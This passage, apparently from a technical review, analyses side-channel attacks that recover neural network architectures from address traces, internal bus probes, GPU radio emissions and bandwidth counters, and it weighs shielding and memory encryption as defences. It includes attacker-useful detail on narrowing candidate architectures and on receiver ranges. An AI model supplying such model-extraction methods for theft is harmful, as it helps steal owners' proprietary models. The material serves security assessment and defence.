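3. Turn the sizes into equations. Suppose a layer has *K* filters of width *R* and a square input image of width *X* with *C* channels. The input then contains *X*<sup>2</sup>*C* values, the weight region *R*<sup>2</sup>*CK* and the output *Y*<sup>2</sup>*K*, where *Y* is the width of the output image.
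4. Add the time. If arithmetic limits the speed, the layer's duration is proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the number of positions at which it applies each filter.
5. Link the layers. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so their dimensions have to match.

The filter's stride and padding connect *X* with *Y*. The stride *S* is the number of points the filter moves at each step, and the padding *P* is the width of the border of zeros that the network adds around the image. The convolution produces an image of width

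*X*′ = (*X* − *R* + 2*P*)/*S* + 1

If a pooling layer follows, it shrinks this image from *X*′ to *Y*. Otherwise the two are equal.

These equations can have several whole-number solutions. For the image classifier AlexNet, Hua and colleagues were left with 24 candidates. The table compares AlexNet's second and third convolutions with an alternative that fits the same trace.

| | AlexNet | Alternative |
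|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 64 filters of 10 × 10 |
| Its weights | 614,400 | 614,400 |
| Its stored output | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Its multiplications | 448 million | 415 million |
| Third convolution | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 384 filters of 6 × 6 |
| Its weights | 884,736 | 884,736 |
| Its multiplications | 150 million | 150 million |

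Only the number of multiplications in the second convolution differs, by about 7%. To use that difference, the attacker would need to predict the layer's duration with an error of less than about 7%.

The 24 candidates come from two options for the first convolution, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth. Three of the six, as the paper lists them, have 1,024 filters of 3 × 3 and would need four times as many weights as the true layer, so the size of the weight region should have excluded them. Removing these three and all options with filters of even width, which are unusual, would leave two candidates that differ only in the padding and pooling of the first layer.

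An attacker can also train the candidates and compare their accuracy. The 24 candidates ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and AlexNet appears to have come fourth, at 57.3%. An attacker who chose the most accurate candidate would therefore have obtained a slightly more accurate network than the victim's, with a different architecture.

The number of candidates need not grow quickly with depth. SqueezeNet, a more complicated classifier, contains eight similar modules in which one convolution feeds two others. The equations allowed 329 versions of the whole network, but only nine if all eight modules had the same structure. Training each of the nine for three passes through the data, instead of the usual 70 or so, was enough to show clear differences in accuracy.

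SqueezeNet also has connections that skip over modules. An address trace shows these directly, because the chip reads results that a much earlier layer wrote. Cieslewicz's contention attack, which had no access to addresses, missed similar connections in the ResNets.

### When skipped zeros reveal more

After each convolution, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing these zeros to memory. Hua and colleagues found that skipping the zeros also leaks information about the weights, even to an attacker who can observe only the writes.

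A simple case shows the principle. Suppose every pixel of an unpadded image is zero except the one in the corner, which has the value *x*. For each filter, only one output depends on that pixel:

*y* = max(0, *wx* + *b*)

Here *w* is the weight that falls on the corner and *b* is the filter's bias. The attacker changes *x* gradually and counts the filter's non-zero outputs. The count changes by one when *wx* + *b* crosses zero, at *x* = −*b*/*w*. If that happens at *x* = 0.5, then *w* = −2*b*. The attacker therefore learns the weight relative to the bias without decrypting anything.

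*HuffDuff: Stealing Pruned DNNs from Sparse Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack on chips built for pruned networks, whose owners have removed many of the weights. The attacker submits images that are all zeros except for a single 1. Shrivastava and Sarangi explain that the attack combines timing with a boundary effect, which arises because a convolution does fewer multiplications at the edge of an image.

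For example, with the usual padding, a 3 × 3 filter passes over a pixel in the middle of the image nine times but over a corner pixel only four times. For a 5 × 5 filter, the numbers are 25 and nine. If the attacker moves the 1 diagonally inwards from the corner, the amount of work stops increasing after one step for the 3 × 3 filter and after two steps for the 5 × 5 filter. Pruning makes the counts less regular, but a layer with many filters should still show the pattern. A chip that multiplies zeros like any other value would do the same amount of work wherever the 1 was.

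### Probing inside the accelerator

An attacker who can also observe traffic inside the chip can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra studied chips in which many small multiplier units pass values directly to their neighbours. Their attacker counts the reads and writes between the chip's internal buffer and these units in each cycle.

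AlexNet's second convolution shows how this helps. On a chip with four rows of 12 units, the attacker counts 614,400 weight reads. The layer has 96 input channels, so *R*<sup>2</sup>*K* = 6,400. Ten combinations of whole numbers satisfy this equation, including both candidates in the table above. The attacker then uses two further observations:

- The reads start to repeat after one row of the output image, which gives its width before pooling, 27.
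- In the second cycle, each row of units needs only two new input values, because neighbouring units pass on the others.

A 5 × 5 filter uses five units per channel, so a row of 12 units processes two channels at once. Two new values are therefore one per channel, which is a stride of 1, and the width equation gives a padding of 2. With a 10 × 10 filter, the row could process only one channel, so the stride would be 2 and the padding 17.5, which is impossible. Similar checks rule out the other eight combinations.

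The method gave a single, correct architecture for each of four networks (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2) on all six simulated accelerators. Weerasena and Mishra report that the attack by Hua and colleagues left 24 candidates for AlexNet and six for LeNet. The improvement comes from extra access as well as a better method, since the attacker must know the accelerator's layout and probe wires inside it.

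Weerasena and Mishra also ran two of the designs on a small reprogrammable chip and got the same result. They built the probes into that chip's design as hardware Trojans, hidden circuits that a dishonest supplier might add. Someone with a finished chip would need laboratory equipment to reach the same wires. The method does not apply directly to networks with sparse layers.

### Why GPUs are harder to read

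On the accelerators above, each layer runs as a clearly separated stretch of work. A GPU runs each layer as one or more kernels, and Hu and colleagues report that a typical network becomes 65 to 1,500 kernels, which makes it hard even to count the layers. The attacker also does not know how the program's addresses correspond to those on the memory bus. Some reads fetch data from temporary workspace rather than weights, and others never reach the bus because the data is already in a cache.

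The same group's *DeepSniffer* (2020) therefore learns the sequence of layers from examples instead of solving equations. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, it uses the relationship between the architecture and hints such as the volume of memory reads and writes. A program trained on labelled kernels can learn, for instance, which combinations of volumes usually belong to a convolution, and apply this to a network it has not seen.

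According to Weerasena and Mishra, the experiment used the GPU's performance counters to imitate a bus probe, so the evidence for a physical attack is weaker than the name suggests. A real probe might miss some transfers or record them with more noise. Data-centre GPUs with HBM would also be difficult to probe, because the wires to the memory run inside the chip's package rather than across a circuit board.

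### How memory activity becomes a radio signal

Emissions avoid the problem of reaching the wires. A GPU's memory runs in step with a clock, an electrical signal that switches billions of times a second, and some of its energy escapes as radio waves. Memory accesses change the currents in the circuit and thereby the strength of these waves. The process resembles AM radio, in which a broadcaster varies the strength of a steady signal to transmit sound. In simplified form,

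received signal = clock signal × activity

An attacker can obtain a rough trace of memory activity by tuning a receiver to the clock frequency and recording the signal's strength over time. The trace contains no addresses or byte counts and does not separate reads from writes, and arithmetic also affects it.

Liang, Zhan and colleagues, in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), used this effect on an NVIDIA RTX 2080. They used a software-defined radio (a receiver tuned by a computer) to record the GPU's signal at 1.7 GHz, one eighth of its memory transfer rate. They placed the antenna two metres away, first in the same room and then behind a 16 cm drywall partition.

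The GPU constantly varies its clock frequency to spread its electromagnetic emissions over a wider band and meet interference rules. This weakens the signal at any one frequency but does not remove it. Liang and colleagues estimated the pattern of variation from a recording and reversed it, which concentrated the signal in a narrow band again. An attacker could make this recording on a GPU of the same type.

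They then identified the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 by eye. A convolution started with strong spikes, followed an arc and ended with a gap, while a fully connected layer looked more even. Short layers, such as pooling, were hard to recognise, but a sudden drop in the length of the next convolution suggested that the image had shrunk.

The length of each segment gave clues to the dimensions. For an input of 224 × 224 points and 64 channels, a convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 lasted 27,479 samples on average, and one with 128 filters lasted 52,760. Other layers differed much less in duration. With 5 × 5 filters and a stride of 2, a convolution with 32 filters lasted 25,517 samples and one with 64 lasted 26,150, with standard deviations of 190 and 300. An attacker would probably need several recordings to tell these two apart.

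Liang and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and give no overall accuracy. Layers became indistinguishable when the GPU processed 28 × 28 pixel images in batches of three, because it had too little work. The experiment is good evidence that the signal carries information about layers, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar network.

### ModelSpy

Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), automated the reconstruction and tested it on networks that were new to their program. Their attack, ModelSpy, uses the same model of radio receiver as Clairvoyance, with a small antenna or a 20 × 20 cm panel. The equipment fits in a 20-litre backpack.

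They tuned the receiver to 5 GHz, just outside the Wi-Fi band. The memory clocks of their GPUs ran above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range, but the modulated signal spread widely enough to be detected between 5 and 6 GHz. After removing noise, they reduced eight million samples a second to 10,000, or one every 0.1 ms.

A neural network then labels each of these samples by layer type, such as convolution or pooling, using the whole recording as context. Other small networks estimate dimensions such as filter size and the number of attention heads.

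Training this system required many labelled examples, which are slow to collect by radio. Xiao and colleagues therefore first trained it on records of DRAM activity from 2,300 architectures, which they collected on their own machines with NVIDIA's profiling tool. They then adapted it with radio recordings from only 260 architectures. Training on the DRAM records first raised the accuracy of the layer labels from 92.5% to 97.6%. This improvement is evidence that the radio signal follows memory activity closely, although other activity also affects it.

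The test covered another 260 architectures on five consumer GPUs: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The architectures had between 2 and 152 layers and included random networks and variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT. The receiver was one metre from the computer.

| What they measured | Average result |
|---|---|
| Samples with the correct layer label | 97.6% |
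| Edits needed to correct the layer sequence, divided by its length | 0.14 |
| Dimensions and other layer settings estimated correctly | 94.0% |

The 97.6% is the share of time in which the program recognised the current layer, not the share of layers or architectures it recovered correctly. A long convolution contributes many samples and a short layer only a few, so a program can miss several short layers and still score well.

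The edit rate is a better measure of the reconstruction, and it averaged about one error for every seven layers. It was 0.046 for AlexNet variants and 0.079 for VGG, but 0.20 for ResNet-101. At 94.0% accuracy per setting, errors are also likely in a large network. If a network had 50 settings and the errors were independent, the program would get all of them right only about 5% of the time.

An approximate copy may be good enough for some attackers. Xiao and colleagues trained reconstructed versions of four image classifiers, and each version's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's.

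Xiao and colleagues tested the effects of distance and walls with the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 unseen architectures per condition. At five metres, the program labelled 86.7% of samples correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right. At seven metres, it labelled only 42.3% of samples correctly. They put the working range at six metres. Walls had less effect than distance. The program labelled about 96% of samples correctly behind wood, concrete or glass, compared with 97.1% without a wall. In a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna, the attack worked from more than ten metres.

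The program's accuracy depends heavily on how closely its training matches the victim's hardware and software. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one GPU and tested it on another of the same generation, it labelled 86% to 92% of samples correctly. Across generations, the average was 70.5%. A program trained only on PyTorch networks reached 66.9% on TensorFlow, but training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%, so an attacker who does not know the victim's setup can train on several.

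The networks in the test also processed between 64 and 784 inputs at once, which makes each layer last longer. The single-user transformer in the earlier example spends 0.2 ms on each block, so ModelSpy would get only two samples per block, too few to distinguish the matrices. ModelSpy reconstructed variants of BERT with an edit rate of 0.093, but for Llama and a model labelled ChatGPT, Xiao and colleagues show only the signals. They leave models spread over several GPUs to future work. The program also has difficulty with layer types or settings missing from its training data, such as filters of even width.

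### Shielding

A metal enclosure can weaken the radio signal before it reaches an attacker. Neither Clairvoyance nor ModelSpy tested one, so its effect has to be estimated from physics. In open air, the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a shield that blocks 99% of the power (20 decibels) should cut the range by a factor of ten, from six metres to about 60 cm. A better antenna could recover part of that distance.

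An ordinary computer case does not provide enough shielding, since Xiao and colleagues measured their distances from the outside of the victim's case, with the GPU inside. A gap in the enclosure lets much of the signal through once its length approaches half a wavelength, which is 3 cm at 5 GHz and about 9 cm at 1.7 GHz. Cables can also carry the signal out unless the installer fits filters where they leave the enclosure.

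Shielding a whole room may be simpler than shielding each machine, but it does not protect against people who work in the room or against bus probes. Guarding against probes requires locks, seals that show when someone has opened the machine, or a chip that hides the addresses as well as the data.

### Which sites face which observer

The risk depends on who can touch the machine and how close other people can stand.

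| Site | Bus probe | Radio receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Edge device, such as a camera or a car computer | Anyone who buys or steals one | Anyone nearby |
| Rented rack in a shared building | Building staff, or an intruder who opens the server | Also other customers and visiting technicians |
| Guarded data centre | The operator's staff and suppliers | Mainly people already inside |

Edge devices are the most exposed because an attacker can take one to a workshop, choose its inputs and repeat the measurement as often as necessary. If the chip uses separate DRAM and leaves addresses unencrypted, the owner should assume that a determined attacker can recover most of a convolutional network's architecture. A device that stays in the owner's possession can still be within range of a receiver, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of computers in lamp posts.

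A locked cage around a rented rack makes it difficult to attach a probe, but other customers may still be able to get within six metres. It is unclear how well a receiver would work there, because the published experiments used consumer GPUs in single computers, whereas a rack may contain dozens of similar GPUs running at once. Their signals would overlap, although a directional antenna might separate some of them. Owners of a valuable architecture could measure their hardware's signal from the neighbouring aisle before paying for shielding.

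A guarded data centre can keep outsiders beyond the demonstrated range, so staff and suppliers are the main concern there. However, the same model may run on a developer's workstation, and Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office. The owner should therefore include offices and test laboratories in the assessment, and keep confidential models off machines within a few metres of a public area.

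## Recovering layers from a bandwidth trace

To reconstruct a network from its bandwidth trace, an attacker has to divide the trace into layers and then work out the type and dimensions of each one. Banerjee and colleagues tested both steps on the VTA prototype. They classified up to 95.3% of layers correctly, but only after giving the classifier the true layer boundaries. When they had to find the boundaries themselves, about two thirds of the boundaries they reported for the deepest network were false.

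### The experiment

The accelerator ran at 100 MHz on a Pynq-Z1, a small development board with a reprogrammable chip and an ordinary Arm processor. The victim models were six image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. *SESAME* used the same board and six networks, with trained models taken from a public collection and converted to 8 bits.

The attacker was a malicious hypervisor who could read the added byte counter every 4 microseconds but saw no data or addresses.

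A counter inside the accelerator gives a much cleaner trace than most attackers could get. *SESAME* ran each network 50 times and found that the median trace stayed constant. An attacker who measures contention, or reads a counter that includes other programs' traffic, would get a noisier trace.

The attacker also needs a library of layers. Before the attack, they use the same kind of accelerator to run every layer the victim model might contain, and record each layer's duration and traffic. Suppose they consider four filter sizes, two strides, five image sizes, and every combination of input and output channel counts in multiples of 64 up to 512. The library then has 4 × 2 × 5 × 8 × 8 = 2,560 layers. With channel counts in multiples of 16, it has 40,960.

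These numbers assume one entry per layer, which is enough only if the victim's compiler chooses the same tiles as the attacker's. Even if both search for the fastest tiles, as the experiment assumes, they may choose different ones, because there are so many ways to tile and schedule a layer. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at several hundred thousand.

### Finding the boundaries

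Without addresses, the attacker cannot see when the chip starts to read back its results, so they look for changes in the pattern of traffic. The 2021 paper describes four steps:

1. Slide a short window along the trace. At each position, calculate the total bytes, the median and peak rates, the standard deviation and a set of wavelet coefficients.
2. Describe each window by how often certain typical patterns occur in it. This "bag of words" method comes from text analysis, where a program summarises a document by counting its words.
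3. Group similar windows together. Places where the trace moves from one group to another are candidate boundaries.
4. Check the candidates against the durations in the library, and discard those that do not fit any known layer.

The statistics in the first step capture different properties of the traffic. In a simple model, weights arrive in bursts at a rate *p*, and the bursts take up a fraction *f* of the time. Then

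average rate = *fp*

standard deviation = *p*√(*f*(1 − *f*))

Both change if the next layer loads its weights more often or in larger tiles. The median is zero when *f* is below one half and *p* when *f* is above one half, so it separates layers that mostly compute from layers that mostly load. The peak is the same for all layers in this model. It helps tell layers apart only if some load more slowly than others even during a burst, for example because their data is scattered across memory.

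None of these statistics shows how the bursts are spaced. Convolution 6 of VGG-16 takes at least 72 ms on the prototype. If it loads its weights in 32 bursts of 18,432 bytes, a burst arrives every 2.25 ms. If it used 16 bursts of 36,864 bytes instead, a burst would arrive every 4.5 ms, but the total, median, peak and standard deviation over the layer would be the same.

Wavelets can distinguish the two cases. In its simplest form, a wavelet coefficient is the difference between the average rate in one stretch of the trace and the average in the next. The attacker calculates these differences for stretches of several lengths. Short stretches reveal the spacing of the bursts, while longer ones reveal a lasting change in traffic, such as one at a layer boundary.

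Choosing a window length that suits every network is difficult. A window shorter than the interval between bursts can make each burst look like a layer boundary. The window would have to be about 10 ms long to cover several bursts of convolution 6. But many convolutions in ResNet-18 need only 4.5 ms of arithmetic on the same chip, so a 10 ms window could mix two or three layers. Banerjee and colleagues blame very short layers for their poor results on the ResNets and leave the choice of window size to future work.

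### How many boundaries were real

Precision is the share of reported boundaries that are real, and recall is the share of real boundaries that the detector reports. Overall accuracy would be misleading. A trace of VGG-16 has at least 150,000 readings and only 11 boundaries in this test, so a detector that never reported a boundary would be right for more than 99.99% of readings.

The table gives the published precision and the number of false boundaries it implies.

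| Network | Real boundaries | Precision | Reported boundaries | False boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1.00 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1.00 | 11 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | about 36 | about 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | 50 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | about 158 | about 106 |

Recall is 1 for every network because, according to *SESAME*, the researchers calculated both figures at the setting where the detector finds every boundary, however many false ones it also reports. A less sensitive setting would miss some boundaries but report fewer false ones. Neither paper gives results for such a setting.

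The papers also report recall for "easy" boundaries, where the traffic differs between the two layers. These figures are no more informative, because they equal the fraction of boundaries that are easy. VGG-16 has 11 boundaries, of which 8 are easy, and its reported recall is 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. The same division gives the reported figures for the other five networks.

The text of the 2021 paper reports that the attack detected 73.9% of all boundaries. This figure contradicts the recall of 1 in the table and differs from the overall share of easy boundaries, which is 112 of 132, or 85%.

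Precision is therefore the only useful result of the boundary test. None of the reported boundaries are false in the three networks without short residual layers, but about half are false across all six networks. In ResNet-50, the false boundaries cut 53 layers into about 159 pieces. A piece of a layer will often match nothing in the library or match the wrong entry.

An attacker could try joining neighbouring pieces until they match a known layer, but there are about 10<sup>42</sup> ways to choose 52 boundaries from 158 candidates. Layer durations would rule out most combinations, but the detector has already used durations to remove false candidates.

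### Which layers and traffic the test covered

VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, 13 of them convolutions. *SESAME* describes the trace as covering all 13 convolutions, but its 11 boundaries separate only 12 layers, so at least one convolution must be missing. If the first convolution ran on the CPU instead of VTA, that would also explain why VGG-11 has six boundaries, enough for only seven of its eight convolutions. It would not explain why AlexNet has four boundaries, which are enough for all five of its convolutions.

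The test also seems to leave out VGG-16's three fully connected layers, which hold about 89% of its weights. The first should be easy to notice because it takes so long to load, but the experiment does not show whether an attacker could work out its dimensions.

There is also some doubt about which traffic the boundary detector used, because *SESAME* and the 2021 paper describe different methods but report the same values for all 24 precision and recall figures. In *SESAME*, the detector starts from the points where the chip finishes writing data, then compares the read and write traffic before and after each one. In the 2021 paper, the attacker records only reads and finds boundaries with the sliding windows described above.

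Two detectors this different are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes on every network. The later paper may have reused the earlier results, or one of the descriptions may be inaccurate. This matters because the end of a write is a strong signal that a layer has finished. If the published precision depended on that signal, it does not show how well an attacker could find boundaries from reads alone. An attacker using contention may be unable to tell reads from writes.

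### Identifying each layer

In the second stage, a classifier receives the part of the trace that belongs to one layer and predicts the layer's type. Banerjee and colleagues tried a support vector machine (SVM), which separates groups of examples with boundaries, and two kinds of neural network. The SVM and the simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), received one set of statistics per layer. The other network, a convolutional neural network (CNN), received a sequence of such sets, so it could also use the order in which the traffic changed. For comparison, the researchers classified the layers by duration alone.

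| Network | Duration only | SVM | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.4% | 81.1% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| Overall, as published | 82.6% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 95.3% |

All of these figures assume the attacker knows exactly where each layer starts and ends, and therefore how long it takes. This is part of why duration does well.

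Banerjee and colleagues attribute duration's lower accuracy on the ResNets to identical neighbouring layers. This explanation is not very convincing, because identical layers have the same correct label once the boundaries are known. A more likely cause is that different layers take the same amount of time. ResNet-18 doubles the number of channels each time it halves the width of the image, which keeps the amount of arithmetic constant. The table shows the network's main 3 × 3 convolutions, using the prototype's maximum speeds.

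| Input → output channels | Image | Weight bytes | Arithmetic time | Time to load weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 → 64 | 56 × 56 | 36,864 | 4.5 ms | 0.09 ms |
| 128 → 128 | 28 × 28 | 147,456 | 4.5 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 256 → 256 | 14 × 14 | 589,824 | 4.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 512 → 512 | 7 × 7 | 2,359,296 | 4.5 ms | 5.9 ms |

The first three should take about the same time, but each moves four times as many weights as the one before. An attacker who can count bytes can therefore distinguish them easily, which is consistent with all three bandwidth classifiers scoring perfectly on ResNet-18.

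Bandwidth probably helps less overall than it appears from the published totals. Weighting each network by its number of layers reproduces the published totals for the three bandwidth classifiers, but gives 87% for duration instead of 82.6%. Bandwidth then adds about 8 percentage points with the best classifier, rather than 13.

The differences between the three classifiers come entirely from ResNet-50. Out of 53 layers, the SVM got 43 right, the MLP 46 and the CNN 46 or 47. Classifying by duration alone got about 44 right, slightly more than the SVM. The evidence that wavelets help is similarly weak. Without them, the CNN's accuracy on ResNet-50 falls to 83.0%, a difference of two or three layers, and its results on the other networks do not change.

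ResNet-50 may be harder because it has many 1 × 1 convolutions that come in similar pairs. For example, one expands 64 channels to 256 and another reduces 256 to 64. Both have 16,384 weights, and they need the same number of multiplications when their inputs have the same height and width. A classifier that relied on weight traffic and duration would easily confuse them. The papers do not list the misclassified layers, so this is a guess.

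The paper also doesn't report how many layer types the classifier had to choose from. An accuracy of 95.3% would be more impressive with thousands of possible layers than with the few dozen that occur in these six networks. The results don't show how the classifier would handle layers missing from the library.

### From single layers to a whole network

A small error rate per layer adds up over a deep network. If a classifier identifies each layer correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all *n* layers right is *a*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a network with 50 layers:

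| Accuracy per layer | Expected wrong layers | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 82.6% | 8.7 | 0.007% |
| 95.3% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% |

The 9% is only a rough guide because the errors were not spread evenly across networks. The CNN classified five networks perfectly but misclassified six or seven layers of ResNet-50. Repeating the measurement would probably not correct many of these errors, since the traces hardly varied between runs.

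An attacker could correct some errors by checking whether neighbouring layers fit together. If one layer produces 64 channels, the next must accept 64, so it cannot be a convolution that reduces 256 channels to 64. If six layers are in doubt and each has three plausible types, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible networks, most of which would probably fail this check. The attacker could then train the remaining candidates briefly and compare their accuracy, as Hua and colleagues did with SqueezeNet.

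Boundary errors are harder to correct because they change the number of layers. With about 106 false boundaries, the attacker has many more than 53 segments to classify. Banerjee and colleagues do not report the combined accuracy of the two stages, which an owner would need to judge the risk of a full reconstruction.

Even a perfect list of layers does not show which connections skip over layers, as some do in ResNets. Without an address trace, an attacker would have to look for extra reads or guess the connections from the order of the layers. Guessing would be easy for a standard ResNet but not for a new design.

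### Other accelerators and optimised compilers

No one appears to have independently replicated this experiment on another NPU. In their later paper *Obsidian*, Banerjee and colleagues assumed the leak existed and worked on making the defence faster. They also wrote that an attacker could use bandwidth to find the size of a user's private input.

The closest independent evidence is Cieslewicz's contention attack, which recovered the order of the layers but not their dimensions. The attacked models ran through TensorRT, NVIDIA's optimiser, which fuses layers and chooses the fastest kernels. An optimised program can therefore still leak its layer sequence.

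Cieslewicz also checked that the contention traces were consistent with the traffic measured by a profiler. He compared traces from two networks using a distance measure that allows for small timing shifts. Traces of the same network were about 0.03 apart, while traces of different networks were 0.32 apart. This is good evidence that traces can be used to identify a network, at least between those two.

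His attempt to use frequencies was less successful. He first converted the traces into spectrograms, which show how strongly a signal varies at each frequency, but they contained too little information. This is unsurprising because his measurements were too slow to show most individual tiles. Wavelets are probably useful mainly to an attacker with a fast byte counter.

Fusion can still hinder an attacker who has prepared for a different compiler. The trace of a convolution fused with the scaling and ReLU that follow it may not match a library entry for the convolution alone. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) disguises networks by limiting how many operations the compiler may fuse, which changes the apparent sequence of layers and the clues to their dimensions.

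*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks fail on networks that TVM has optimised by fusion. To handle these networks, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise fusion patterns in GPU traces and predict which operations are present. A second model infers the layers from the order of the operations. They report better results than earlier methods and success with both convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

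This result shows that fusion is not a dependable defence against an attacker who trains on fused programs. The result is only indirect evidence about bandwidth, because GPU traces can include much more than memory traffic. The VTA experiment also used TVM, and the same software produced the attacker's library and the victim's program, so fusion may have made little difference there.

Other signals could make up for a poor boundary detector. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* points out that many accelerators reconfigure themselves before each layer. The settings travel over a separate, slower bus, so an attacker who probes that bus can find the boundaries and count the layers by seeing when it is active, even if the weight traffic is hidden.

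### Large language models

No published experiment appears to reconstruct the architecture of a large language model from memory bandwidth alone. In their survey of attacks on deep-learning hardware, Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformers as a direction for future research. The nearest result is from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who used power and temperature to distinguish between transformers that their classifier had been trained on.

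Some recent attacks on language models try to recover the generated text rather than the architecture. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the output of a model running on a local computer from traces of the processor's cache. It targets the step that converts each generated token into text. This step works in much the same way across models, so the attack's success does not suggest that an attacker could recover a model's layers.

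The method used on VTA would need changes to work on a transformer generating text for a single user, because the total, median and peak rates hardly change from one matrix to the next. The attacker would also have far fewer readings. In the 32-block example, the VTA counter would give about four per attention matrix, compared with 18,000 for a VGG-16 convolution that takes 72 ms.

However, the identical blocks give the attacker many chances to identify the same layers. If the attacker identified each block correctly 88% of the time and the errors were random, the most common answer among the 32 would almost certainly be right. The calculation for a 50-layer network would therefore greatly underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Repetition would not correct a systematic error, such as one caused by two designs that always produce the same trace, because the attacker would make the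 same mistake on every block.

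## Checking what memory encryption hides

An attacker who works from a bandwidth trace never reads a weight or an address, so it is not obvious that encrypting either would stop the attack. The argument that the leak survives encryption has three premises:

1. Encryption leaves the number and timing of memory transfers roughly as they were.
2. The number and timing depend on the network's layers.
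3. Someone can measure them finely enough to recover the layers.

If all three conditions hold, encryption alone does not hide the architecture. The first condition needs the most checking, because "encryption" can mean several protections that hide different things.

### What each protection removes

Secure processors commonly encrypt data in counter mode, which Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe for accelerators. The chip takes the address *A* of a block and a version number *n*, which increases with every write to that block, and encrypts the pair with a secret key *k*. It then combines the result with the data *U*:

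*V* = *U* ⊕ AES<sub>*k*</sub>(*A* ‖ *n*)

The symbol ‖ joins the two numbers, and ⊕ flips each bit of the data where the other value has a 1. The encrypted block *V* is therefore the same length as *U*. The chip can do the AES calculation while the data is in transit, so a read takes little longer than it would without encryption.

Integrity checks detect changes to the memory. With each block, the chip stores a message authentication code (MAC) that nobody can compute without the key. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old MAC, so the chip also keeps a tree of further codes whose root never leaves the chip. These checks add memory traffic and do not hide any information.

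Link encryption protects data moving between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the driver for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs passes encrypted data through staging buffers in unprotected main memory. Someone watching the link should therefore see the buffers' addresses instead of the weights' storage locations.

Address encryption hides the location in each memory command, so the memory must be able to decrypt it. Banerjee and colleagues cite two such designs from 2017, InvisiMem and ObfusMem. The same address must encrypt differently each time, or an observer could still recognise when the chip returns to that location. Address encryption works fully only if the system also encrypts the data afresh for each transfer. In counter mode, a weight block that isn't rewritten has the same encrypted form at every read,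 so an observer could recognise it without knowing its address.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) keeps moving the encrypted data around and replaces each access with several, so the locations an observer sees reveal nothing about the ones the program requested. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava) gives a minimum of about log *N* accesses for each one requested, where *N* is the number of addresses.

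| Protection | Contents | Addresses | Access count | Write-to-read distance | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data encryption | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Integrity checks | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, but larger | Visible |
| Link encryption, on that link | Hidden | Buffers only | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | Visible | Visible |
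| Address encryption, with fresh data encryption | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| ORAM | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible, but multiplied | Visible, but longer |

A bandwidth trace uses only the last two columns, and none of the five protections hides either of them.

### Whether the extra traffic blurs the trace

Version numbers rarely all fit on the chip, so the chip has to fetch them from DRAM along with the data. SGX, a trusted execution environment in Intel processors, used a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which added 11% to memory traffic. In the MgX simulations, conventional encryption and integrity checks together increased memory accesses during inference by 29.0% on average.

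For long sequential reads, which are typical of weights, this extra traffic grows in proportion to the data. If each MAC takes eight bytes, one 64-byte line holds the MACs for eight blocks, and another holds their version numbers. For every 512 bytes of weights, the chip therefore reads another 128 bytes, or 25% more. The upper levels of the tree add almost two percentage points, for a total of about 27%, close to the simulated average.

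The fifth layer in the published VGG-16 trace loads tiles of either 9,216 or 18,432 bytes, depending on which convolution it is. With this protection, the bursts would grow to about 11,700 or 23,400 bytes, but the larger would still be twice the size of the smaller.

Durations would change less evenly. On the VTA prototype, arithmetic limits convolution 9 of VGG-16, so it would still take 72 ms, but the first fully connected layer would take about 326 ms to load instead of 257 ms. The trace would differ in the same way at every inference, so an attacker who profiled layers on the same kind of protected chip would record the same changes in the library.

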